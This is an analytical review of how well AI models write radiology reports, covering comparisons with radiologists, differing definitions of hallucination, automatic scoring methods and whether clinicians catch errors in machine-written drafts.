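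MAIRA-X, a model built by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had the opposite weakness and left out more than the radiologists did. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested it on 600 X-ray examinations. Unlike the models in Seoul, MAIRA-X could use side views, the previous X-ray and report, and the reason for the examination.

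Half of the examinations matched the mix of patients Mayo planned to use the model on. Every examination in the other half showed at least one line or tube, such as a breathing tube or a catheter in a large vein. In intensive care, radiologists spend much of their time on these devices and must report whether each tip is in a safe place.

Six senior radiologists and three residents reviewed the reports without knowing their source. Two seniors and one resident read each report sentence by sentence, corrected what was wrong and added what was missing. They were told not to edit for style. They called an error critical if the treating doctor needed to know about it and it could endanger the patient or misdirect care.

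| | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one incorrect sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the critical error rates as comparable, although the difference is statistically significant. MAIRA-X made only slightly more incorrect statements than the radiologists, but about 60% more of its reports had an omission, which is worrying because omissions are the main danger in a draft.

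The three most senior reviewers then re-examined every case anyone had marked as critical and kept only the errors that at least two of them confirmed. This reduced the critical error rate to 1.2% for the original reports and 3.1% for MAIRA-X. The difference in percentage points hardly changed, but the model's rate was now about two and a half times the radiologists', because the closer review had ruled out more than half of the radiologists' critical errors and only about a third of the model's.

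MAIRA-X also had an advantage because its training reports and test images both came from Mayo. The public MAIRA-2, which was trained on other hospitals' data, did much worse on Mayo's images in automated scoring. A hospital with different scanners, patients or reporting habits shouldn't expect the same critical error rate of 4.6%.

A smaller study in Brisbane also found that the machine's reports left out too much. In *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues showed three consultant radiologists a machine-written and a human report on each of 120 X-ray examinations, without saying which was which. The consultants preferred the machine's report or rated the two as equal in 43% of comparisons. They more often preferred the human reports for completeness and accuracy, and the machine's for readability.

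The models' designs may partly explain why some report too much and others too little. AIRead's image encoder marks suspicious areas and sorts them into 61 categories before the language model writes anything. KARA-CXR also includes a detector of this kind, and developers can usually make a detector more sensitive if they accept more false alarms. MAIRA-X has no separate detector, which may make it more likely to describe a doubtful area as normal. But the radiologists' reports differed too. A model can easily write a more complete report than one of five words, and Mayo's reports were much fuller than that.

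Models that write reports are considerably better than their predecessors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Generative artificial intelligence comparable in terms of clinical accuracy and report quality* describes a 2023 test in which six emergency doctors rated reports on 500 chest X-rays and scored an early model's about as highly as radiologists'. Emergency doctors, however, are less likely than radiologists to notice when a report has missed something subtle. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, radiologists later judged reports by a model called Flamingo-CXR. At least half of the panel rated its report as good as or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of inpatient and outpatient cases, but in only 56.1% of intensive care cases. The figure was highest, at 94%, for X-rays with no relevant abnormality.

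### Rare findings

None of the models tested in Seoul found any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs that can be a sign of tuberculosis. All of them also missed the one case of pneumoperitoneum, free air in the abdomen that often means a perforated bowel. The radiologists' reports left out the same 11 findings.

Other uncommon findings went little better:

| Finding on CT | Patients | Radiologists | AIRead | Best of the other models |
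|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the heart | 59 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cavity in the lung | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Not all of these were errors. A CT shows things that an X-ray can't, and fluid around the heart often looks like an enlarged heart on an X-ray. Lingshu reported none of the nine pneumothoraces, which is harder to excuse. One of them, in a 26-year-old with chest pain, was large, and every other model reported it.

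When the radiologists and the model both miss every case, the correlation between their misses can't be calculated, but a second reader adds nothing. Someone checking an AIRead draft for miliary nodules would get no help from the draft, and the Seoul radiologists' record suggests they would seldom spot the nodules on their own. Findings that show poorly on an X-ray need a different scan.

There are also too few cases to measure how well any model detects these conditions. A model that finds none of ten cases could still have a true sensitivity of up to 31%, and a single case of free air provides almost no evidence. If one patient in 478 has free air, researchers would need about 48,000 similar patients to collect 100 cases.

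They can avoid this by adding uncommon cases to the test. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of AIRead, which reported 181 of 190 pneumothoraces (95.3%). In Seoul, AIRead reported 7 of 9, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 97%. The two tests also used different standards. Hong and colleagues counted only the pneumothoraces that radiologists had marked on the X-ray, which leaves out any that only a CT would show.

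An overall error rate gives rare findings very little weight. If one patient in 478 has free air, a model that misses every case would raise its serious error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Better descriptions of common effusions could more than offset that increase, so the overall rate could improve even if the model never reported a perforated bowel.

More training examples may not be enough to make a model reliable at recognising dangerous findings. Mayo's records contained about 1.5 million mentions of lines and tubes, and 8.4% of them, more than 120,000, described a misplaced one. Sharma and colleagues doubled the weight of these cases in training, but MAIRA-X was still poor at recognising misplaced devices. Many dangerous findings are far rarer than misplaced tubes, so there are fewer examples to train on.

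### MRI, CT and general-purpose models

Huang and colleagues' review included only 10 studies on MRI and 11 on CT or related scans. A chest X-ray is one or two images, but an MRI examination can contain hundreds across several series, and the model has to combine what they show.

In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged 40 machine-written and 60 original reports on liver MRIs, without knowing which were which or the proportion of each. They accepted 75% and 70% of the machine-written reports, and 95% and 100% of the originals. The model performed worst on patients with more than one lesion. In one example, it described the after-effects of tumour treatment as two active tumours, which could lead a doctor to repeat treatment unnecessarily.

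The paper gives a kappa of 0.97 for agreement between the two radiologists, which can't be right. Their acceptance rates alone mean they disagreed on at least five of the 100 reports, which would keep kappa below 0.93. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap between machine and human reports is large enough.

Radiologists' reports were also rated clearly higher than machine-written ones for MRIs of the lower back. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a board-certified radiologist gave the machine's reports median scores of 2 for findings and 2 for conclusions, compared with 3 and 4 for the radiologists' reports. Two residents also preferred the radiologists' reports.

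GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did badly in an early test. Hong and colleagues asked four radiologists whether they would sign each chest X-ray report as their own without changes. The reviewers said yes to 73.3% of radiologists' reports, 70.5% of the specialised model's and only 29.6% of GPT-4Vision's. But GPT-4Vision dates from 2023, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since, so its score is a poor guide to how current ones would do.

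Hong and colleagues also had the reviewers rank the three reports on each image. The reviewers put the specialised model's report first in 60% of rankings, though they were slightly less willing to sign its reports than the radiologists'. A report can be the best of three and still need a correction, so a preference score doesn't measure the error rate.

### Reviewers rarely flag the same errors

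At Mayo, three reviewers read every report, but 82% of the errors were flagged by only one reviewer (85% for the original reports and 80% for MAIRA-X's). The reviewers agreed even less than these figures indicate, because Sharma and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing even if they changed the same sentence in different ways.

In one case, MAIRA-X wrote that the tip of a new catheter was in the large vein above the heart, where it belongs. One reviewer changed the tip's location in the report to a different vein, and another wrote that the catheter had looped back into the neck. Both called the error critical. The third reviewer accepted the report unchanged.

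The reviewers in Seoul also agreed little about serious errors. Kappa for a 3b score was 0.21 on the radiologists' reports and 0.07 on AIRead's. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, but the reviewers also often disagreed about which reports deserved a 3b. Kappa and the overall 3b rates together imply that when one reviewer gave a radiologist's report a 3b, a second reviewer did the same only about 32% of the time. For AIRead's reports, the figure was about 12%.

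AIRead's lead did not come from the quirks of individual reviewers. By the same calculation, two or more reviewers gave a 3b to at most 9 of AIRead's 478 reports (1.9%), compared with at least 22 of the radiologists' reports (4.6%) and possibly as many as 64. AIRead would therefore still have the lower error rate by majority vote, though both rates would fall.

In Brisbane, all three consultants gave the same answer on only 36% of the X-rays (kappa 0.13). Some of this disagreement is a matter of preference, since one radiologist may want every old rib fracture listed and another may find the list distracting.

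Reviewers seem to be especially inconsistent in judging how serious an error is. *RadMatch* (2026) used a language model to rewrite reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen and insert up to seven errors in each, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists then logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings, but rated only 29% of them significant. They disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed. A study that counts only serious errors therefore relies on the judgement that reviewers make least consistently.

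### Why radiologists score 13.9% in one study and 3.0% in another

The Mayo and Seoul studies counted different things, so the difference in skill between their radiologists could be small, even though Mayo's appear to make far fewer serious errors.

The gap is larger than it looks because the definitions differ. Mayo's critical errors include understandable misses, which a RADPEER 3b excludes. The closer match from Seoul is therefore the share of reports with a 2b or 3b, which was 30.3%, ten times Mayo's 3.0%.

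The Seoul patients were ill enough to need a CT on the same day, and 84% of those CTs showed something abnormal, so most of the patients had an abnormality that an X-ray report could miss. Their doctors' reports were only about five words long. The Seoul reviewers could quickly choose a score for each report, whereas Mayo's reviewers had to write out every correction, so some may have left doubtful cases uncorrected. Mayo's reviewers could also look at the previous X-ray, which helps to show whether a shadow is new.

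Differences between individual reviewers probably explain less. If an error counts only when a majority of reviewers agree on it, the radiologists' rate is at least 4.6% in Seoul, even for 3b scores alone, and 1.2% at Mayo. Neither study can show how much of the remaining gap comes from the patients, the length of the reports or how strict the reviewers were.

The same problem affects ratings of acceptability. This table lists the main chest X-ray comparisons and the share of reports that reviewers would have accepted unchanged.

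| Study | Images or patients | Reviewers | Radiologists' reports | Machine's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues (AIRead) | 478 | 3 | 43.5% | 58.2% |
| Hong and colleagues (early AIRead) | 2,145 | 4 | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Hwang and colleagues, in AuntMinnie (KARA-CXR) | 1,539, including intensive care | 7 | 75.7% | 66.8% |
| Sharma and colleagues (MAIRA-X) | 600 | 9 | 84.5% | 79.4% |

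The radiologists' scores vary by 41 percentage points between studies, but within each study the machine's score is within 15 points of the radiologists'. So a report's chance of being accepted depends more on which study it was in than on whether a radiologist or one of these models wrote it.

A machine's score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a human comparison. In *CPVB-RG* (2026), radiologists judged 60.7% of a model's reports on 135 chest X-rays to be completely correct. That would be higher than the rate for radiologists in Seoul but far lower than the rate for those at Mayo. The researchers also chose the X-rays to cover 14 categories of finding, so the sample didn't reflect how common each one is in practice.

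Comparing two models across studies is just as unreliable. Sharma and colleagues compare MAIRA-X's critical error rate of 4.6% with Flamingo-CXR's 18%, but acknowledge that the images were different. The gap between machine and human reports within each study is better evidence of progress. It was more than 10 percentage points for Flamingo-CXR and less than 2 for MAIRA-X. Some of that improvement may not be real, though, because lenient reviewers also shrink the gap by flagging fewer errors in both kinds of report.

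AIRead and MAIRA-X had similar figures (5.3% and 4.6%), but AIRead did much better than the radiologists it was compared with, while MAIRA-X did somewhat worse than the radiologists in its own comparison. Determining which model writes better reports would require the same reviewers to score both models' reports on the same patients.

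## Why do reported hallucination rates differ so much?

Published hallucination rates for report-writing software range from 0.3% of reports to more than 80% of answers. Some models are worse than others, but researchers also count different mistakes as hallucinations and divide by different totals. A model with a 1% rate can be more dangerous than one with a 40% rate, because most definitions don't count it as a hallucination when a draft fails to mention a disease the patient has.

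### What researchers count

In their Seoul comparison, Lim and colleagues counted a hallucination only when a report contained something that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a measurement, the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier scan. AIRead hallucinated in 0.3% of its reports by this definition. It also falsely reported a nodule or mass in 46 of the 478 patients, but these counted as ordinary errors. MAIRA-2 had the highest hallucination rate, 17.4%, yet it made far fewer serious errors than Lingshu, which had a rate of 11.0%. One likely reason for MAIRA-2's high rate is that it was built to use earlier images, which the researchers withheld.

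A broader method counts as a hallucination every finding the model names that is missing from the radiologist's report. *CogRad* (Khan, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a chest X-ray model with a built-in check. The check scores each sentence of a draft against the image, and the draft is rewritten up to twice if any sentence scores too low. Even so, about 44% of the findings and devices the model named were absent from the radiologists' reports in both datasets tested. The model also left out 41–44% of those the radiologists had mentioned. "No finding" was among the most frequent hallucinations, so the count includes some drafts that wrongly called a patient healthy.

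Khan and colleagues also report an F1 score that doesn't match their other figures. F1 combines the share of a draft's findings that are in the reference report with the share of the reference report's findings that are in the draft. On the larger dataset, those shares are 56% and 59%, which should give an F1 of about 0.57, but the reported score is 0.27. Averaging F1 across reports instead of pooling all the findings might explain the gap.

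Some researchers ask doctors whether a report contains anything wrong. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, RG-MVR, that was trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. In an early review, clinicians found incorrect or unsupported content in 13 of the 22 cases, including invented comparisons with earlier scans in 8. They also found that the report missed a major finding in 15 cases.

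Rates are much lower when the software only rearranges a report that a radiologist has already written. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the text of German reports into templates. Residents then checked the results against the original text and found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. The model never processed the images, so if the radiologist had missed a tumour, the new version would omit it too, without affecting the rate.

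At the other extreme, in *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) counted omissions as hallucinations. They asked six models three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays and used software to compare the answers with labels taken from the radiologists' reports. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026), also lists missed findings among hallucinations.

| Study | Task | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
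|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Write a report from one frontal X-ray | Content that such an image can't provide | 0.3–17.4% of reports, depending on the model |
| Puttkammer and colleagues | Sort an existing report into a template | Text that the original report doesn't support | 1.0% of X-ray reports, 1.5% of CT reports |
| Khan and colleagues | Write a chest X-ray report | A finding or device absent from the radiologist's report | 44% of those the draft names |
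| Fan and colleagues | Write a chest X-ray report at an unfamiliar hospital | Anything incorrect or unsupported | 59% of examinations |
| Wang and Li | Answer three types of question about a chest X-ray | An invented or omitted finding | 62–82% of answers, depending on the model |

### One set of mistakes, several rates

The choice of unit alone can change a rate more than tenfold. Fan and colleagues also used software to reduce each report to a fixed list of labels for common findings. Their percentages imply that RG-MVR's 22 drafts from Dalian asserted 24 labels, of which 21 were absent from the radiologists' reports. Those 21 mistakes can appear in a paper as any of these figures:

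- 87.5% of the labels that the drafts asserted (21 of 24)
- 7.4% of the labels that should have been negative (21 of 285)
- 41% of reports with at least one false label (9 of 22)

Two physicians later reviewed drafts for the same 22 patients and found something incorrect or unsupported in 20 of them (91%), compared with 59% in the earlier review. Fan and colleagues warn against comparing the two reviews, which used different procedures and definitions. They also could not confirm which files the reviewers had seen.

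Some of the variation is real. On X-rays from the American hospital that supplied the training data, the label-based hallucination rate was 39.1%, less than half the Dalian figure. Unfamiliar patients and scanners probably explain part of that gap, although 24 labels are too few to measure how much.

Hallucination rates also depend on what the model is asked to do. Wang and Li tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its hallucination rate was 30% when it was asked whether a particular finding was present, 87% when it was asked to describe everything visible, and 97% when it was asked to list possible diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses will include some that the patient doesn't have, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to how the model would write a report.

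### Why a low rate doesn't make a draft safe

Many hallucinations are harmless. An invented kidney cyst, for example, will rarely change a patient's treatment. In the *RadMatch* study of CT reports with planted errors, four radiologists logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were hallucinations. They graded 71% of the hallucinations clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant.

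The radiologists thought that about 260 of the roughly 900 hallucinations would change treatment or follow-up. The proportion was almost the same for all other errors combined. So we can tell very little about how serious a mistake is from knowing that it is a hallucination.

The 57% depends on which errors the researchers chose to plant, so it doesn't measure how often a drafting model hallucinates. The grading is still informative, because the radiologists found only 3 errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. The harmless hallucinations must therefore mostly have been planted.

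A high rate can also come from one recurring mistake. When the same researchers tested drafting models, Merlin's drafts included a hysterectomy for 86% of the abdominal CTs whose original report described a prostate. A radiologist would soon learn to delete that sentence, but errors by another model, CT-CHAT, would be harder to spot. Its drafts included atelectasis, a partly collapsed area of lung, for 57% of the chest CTs whose original report mentioned it and 49% of the others, so a radiologist would learn almost nothing from seeing the word in a draft.

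The bigger problem with relying on a hallucination rate is that it ignores omissions. A program that printed the same normal report for every patient, without using the image, would never invent a tumour but would miss every real one. RadMatch includes this kind of template as a baseline. On a large set of American hospital X-rays, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report, and the best of ten models averaged 2.08. Only three of the ten models did better than the template.

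CT models did worse. They had significantly fewer errors than the template in only two of 41 comparisons. In 38 they had more errors, because their unsupported findings outnumbered the real findings they correctly reported.

This comparison treats an invented finding as being as bad as a missed one. Many radiologists would disagree, since they can check an invented nodule against the image. If an invented finding counts only a quarter as much as a missed one, the models beat the template in 13 of the 41 comparisons, which is many more than under equal weighting but still a minority.

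A developer can also lower a model's hallucination rate by making it report fewer findings. Wang and Li combined the answers of six models by weighted vote, which cut invented findings by up to 85% but increased omissions. The first figure alone would make the combined system look much safer, so omissions need to be counted separately and graded for severity in the same way.

### How software scores a draft

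Radiologists don't have time to check thousands of drafts for every new model, so researchers mostly use software that compares each draft with a radiologist's report on the same image. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Moderate left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The model's draft reads "Moderate right pleural effusion. Nodule in the right upper lobe." *RadMatch* would score the draft in three steps, using a language model for most of the scoring.

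1. It splits both reports into single findings and gives each one a level of urgency. Here each report contains two.
2. It pairs findings that describe the same thing. The two effusions form a pair even though they are on different sides. "No pneumothorax" and the nodule have no partner.
3. It grades the differences. The wrong side is a major error and the nodule is an unsupported finding, which makes two significant errors. The missing "no pneumothorax" adds a third only if the doctor who ordered the X-ray had asked about it.

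This draft would have no hallucinations under Lim and colleagues' definition, because a frontal X-ray could show everything the draft describes. Khan and colleagues' method would give a rate of 50%, assuming its word list ignores left and right. The rate would be 100% if a doctor judged whether the draft contains anything wrong, because the doctor would say yes.

Older automatic scores were cruder. RadGraph F1 extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them from the machine-written report and the radiologist's report, then measures the overlap. RadCliQ combines several such scores to predict how many errors a radiologist would count. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* describes a 2023 study in which researchers compared the automatic scores of the time with the judgement of six radiologists and found that the scores misinterpreted some clinical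 errors and overlooked others.

Newer methods use a language model as a judge, giving it both reports and having it return a list of errors, a count or an overall score. GREEN sorts significant errors into six categories, and CRIMSON also weights errors by severity and accounts for the patient's circumstances.

RadMatch's developers compared these scores with radiologists' error counts using Kendall's tau, which measures how often the two agree on which draft in a pair has more errors. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Ignoring ties, 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four.

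| Score | X-rays, all errors (ReXVal) | X-rays, significant errors (RadEvalExpert) | X-rays, all errors (RadPref) | CT, all errors (RadMatch's own set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | not available | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
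| Number of words in the draft | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

RadMatch comes closest to the radiologists on all four sets. For significant errors on CT, it agreed with the radiologists slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.45 against 0.40), mainly because the radiologists agreed so little among themselves.

The bottom row of the table shows how well a draft's word count predicts its number of errors. On ReXVal, word count does about as well as RadCliQ, and on RadEvalExpert it does at least as well as GREEN and CRIMSON. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) suggests this is because a report with more findings gives radiologists more chances to count an error. A score elsewhere in the table can therefore look accurate partly because it tracks report length.

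RadMatch's lead is also less impressive than it looks. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested GREEN on the X-ray drafts from the same RadEval project. GREEN's usual score had a tau of 0.33, but a plain count of the errors it listed reached 0.56. When RadMatch's developers asked their language model for the number of significant errors in a single step, the result was also 0.56, against 0.52 for the full method. The main benefit of RadMatch's extra steps is that a radiologist can see which finding produced each error and overrule it.

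**A score that ranks drafts well can still miscount their errors.** On the CT reports, RadMatch found 2.2 errors per draft with one language model as judge and 2.9 with another. It counted more significant errors than radiologists did on the CT drafts (1.15 versus 0.77 per draft) but fewer on RadEvalExpert (2.18 versus 3.94). When three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions, they agreed that 94% of the errors it had flagged were errors, but they agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings. They could see RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

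Language models used as judges also seem to be worst at catching omissions. Bologna and colleagues planted between one and three errors in otherwise correct reports. The models found most of the false findings but undercounted the omissions whenever a report had more than one. Automatic scores may therefore be too high for models that leave things out.

**The reference report may be wrong.** All these methods treat the radiologist's report as correct, so a real finding that the radiologist left out counts as a hallucination when the model reports it. In Lim and colleagues' study, AIRead reported a pleural effusion in 160 patients, and CT showed that 22 of these reports (14%) were false. The radiologists reported an effusion in only 94 patients. If their reports had been the reference, at least 66 of AIRead's 160 effusions (41%) would have counted as hallucinations, even though at least 44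 of those 66 were real. Some of the 44% in Khan and colleagues' study could be real findings too.

Scoring a draft directly against the image would avoid this, but current software isn't good enough at it. *RadRef* (2026) scores reports without a reference. Its developers had two radiologists mark the errors in 200 reports on 100 chest X-rays, half written by models and half by radiologists. *RadRef* agreed with the radiologists about which of the two reports on an X-ray was better in 63% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

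### What a rate needs to come with

Two hallucination rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, definition, severity scale and reference standard, and come from a similar mix of patients. The patient mix is easy to overlook. BiomedCLIP, one of Wang and Li's models, had a rate of 8% on normal X-rays and 81% on those with exactly one finding. Their definition includes omissions, and a normal X-ray has no findings to omit. A hospital could get almost any rate between these two figures by changing the share of normal X-rays in the test.

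An evaluation of chest X-ray drafts could state these five things as follows.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Reports with at least one hallucination, plus the average number per report |
| Definition | Any finding, comparison, measurement or history that the images and supplied information don't support; omissions counted separately |
| Severity | Would change treatment or follow-up, according to at least two of three radiologists |
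| Reference standard | Same-day CT to check whether a reported finding is real; a panel that reads the X-ray before seeing the draft to decide what the draft should have included |
| Case mix | 1,000 consecutive emergency patients, with the share of abnormal X-rays and the number of cases of each important finding |

The reference standard has two parts because CT can prove that a reported nodule exists, but it would be unfair to mark a draft wrong for omitting a nodule visible only on CT.

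The definition also has to include what input the software received, since that determines whether a comparison with an earlier scan has any support. Evaluators should name the exact version of any language model used for scoring and keep it fixed, since changing the scoring model can change the count by a third.

With those details, a result might read "8% of drafts contained a hallucination and 2% a clinically significant one; 12% omitted a visible finding and 5% a clinically significant one". These numbers are invented, but a radiologist could use figures like them to see that the model's omissions are more dangerous than its hallucinations, which the 8% hallucination rate alone would not show. The same reviewers should score radiologists' reports on the same patients for comparison.

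## Do clinicians notice the errors in a machine-written draft?

The detection rate, the share of a draft's errors that the radiologist notices and corrects, matters as much as the number of errors in the draft, because unnoticed errors stay in the final report. Researchers have barely measured this rate for complete machine-written reports. They have more evidence on simpler AI output, such as a mark on a mammogram. It shows that radiologists often accept wrong suggestions, and that they can overlook a cancer because the software missed it.

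### Tests on whole drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CTs. For half of the scans they started from a draft, and for the other half from the all-normal template that radiologists ordinarily edit. The language model GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the scans' original reports into that template, and it planted one to three errors, such as false findings and omissions, in half of the drafts.

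An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Reports averaged 0.27 such errors with drafts and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts.

Those averages correspond to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 errors in 29. With counts this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% lower to 75% higher with drafts than without them, so we can't conclude from this experiment that readers stay vigilant.

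The counts also combine planted errors that the readers missed with errors the readers made themselves. If the drafts contained 30 planted errors, two for each faulty draft, and all 8 errors in the final reports were among them, the readers missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. If the readers instead made all 8 themselves, they missed no planted error that mattered.

Two features of the study design favoured the drafts. Readers without a draft started from a template that listed every organ as normal, so an omission in a draft left readers no worse off than the template did. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, which helped readers check for false findings but not for omissions. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

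Later experiments have used drafts from real models, but none appears to have counted how many draft errors remained in the signed reports. In *Astra* (2026), six radiologists between them reported 80 CT scans with and without drafts, and senior colleagues scored the reports without knowing which had started from drafts. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists did much the same with 50 chest X-rays. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a larger study with 20 radiologists, took place in a hospital where senior doctors check every report that juniors prepare, so its final reports were checked twice. A good score for a final report can mean that the radiologist corrected the draft or that the draft needed no correction.

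If clinicians notice about 70% of errors, researchers would need roughly 320 errors to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If one draft in 20 contains a serious error, they would need about 6,500 drafts, and an expert would have to identify what was wrong in each. Planting errors would take much less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes.

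The Mayo Clinic comparison allows a rough estimate for a model's own errors, because 80% of the errors flagged in MAIRA-X's reports had a flag from just one of the three reviewers. If each reviewer independently catches a share d of all errors, and all errors are equally easy to spot, the share of flagged errors that only one reviewer flags is

3d(1 − d)² / (1 − (1 − d)³)

This equals 80% when the detection rate, d, is about 19%. Many of the flags were probably matters of opinion, so the detection rate for clear mistakes must have been higher. But Sharma and colleagues asked their reviewers to correct whatever was wrong, and a busy radiologist signing routine reports is unlikely to look harder than those reviewers did.

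### Do radiologists learn a model's habits or stop checking?

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues followed five radiologists as they used KARA-CXR's draft reports on 756 chest X-rays. Reading time fell from 25.8 seconds in the initial tests to 19.3 seconds by the end, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The share of drafts the radiologists accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

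This could be because radiologists have got used to the model's phrasing, stopped rewriting sentences that were already fine, and learned which statements to distrust. It could also be because they have become complacent. We can't tell which from the acceptance rate, as this invented example of 1,000 drafts shows.

| Drafts accepted unchanged | At the start | Later, after learning | Later, with complacency |
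|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts (700) | 500 | 570 | 510 |
| Faulty drafts (300) | 46 | 32 | 92 |
| All drafts | 546 | 602 | 602 |

In both cases the acceptance rate rises from 54.6% to 60.2%, but the number of faulty reports clinicians accept falls by a third in one and doubles in the other. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to include drafts with known errors at the beginning and the end.

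We can't tell from reading times either, since people get faster at any new task. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts on normal X-rays and 52.6% on abnormal ones, so they weren't approving everything. Hong and colleagues caution that the higher acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They also say it is not yet known whether longer exposure changes what radiologists will accept.

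Radiologists respond to drafts differently, which average results can hide. In another of Hong's experiments, one radiologist who remained sceptical of the drafts took longer with them than without, while the others tended to accept them more readily, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. Judging staff by speed would penalise the sceptical radiologist, who may be the one catching the errors.

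Some radiologists now spend very little time on each draft. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time for normal chest X-rays fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds with AI drafts. A quarter of those reports took 8 seconds or less. This speed isn't necessarily reckless, because experienced readers don't look at a chest X-ray for long even when they write the report themselves.

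Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) studied this with an eye tracker in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*. Eight readers reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times: in free text, with an empty template, and with a template that software had filled in. Four readers were novices (medical students and new residents), and the other four were residents who had each reported thousands of chest X-rays.

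| Time with eyes fixed on each X-ray | Free text | Empty template | Prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Experienced residents | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The novices looked at the image far less once the software had filled in the template, while the time residents spent looking at it hardly changed. However, the drop from the empty to the prefilled template was not statistically significant. Everyone also used the prefilled template last, so the drop may partly be due to the novices getting used to the task and the images.

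With the prefilled template, novices' agreement with a panel of six experts rose to a kappa of 0.71, the same as the residents'. The software alone scored 0.81, so the readers' edits made the template less accurate overall. Khoobi and colleagues had described the software as a "work in progress" that might make mistakes, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. Radiologists can therefore err by overruling a correct draft as well as by missing a draft's errors.

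The template covered only a few findings, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and readers using it also spent less time looking at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the chest cavity. This happened with the empty template as well. A draft that never mentions the shoulder could presumably lead readers to spend less time checking it for fractures.

### What radiologists do with wrong suggestions

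Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for what the machine left out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the main results of the most relevant recent experiment, by Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI tool. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14, so it was wrong in nearly half.

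For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less in these cases, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why detections fell by nearly half. Readers may also have seen suspicious areas and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

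False alarms had the opposite effect. When the software marked something harmless, the readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women than they did unaided, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The marks came with scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one published example, the software gave three harmless areas scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that mammogram unaided, but only two did so with the software.

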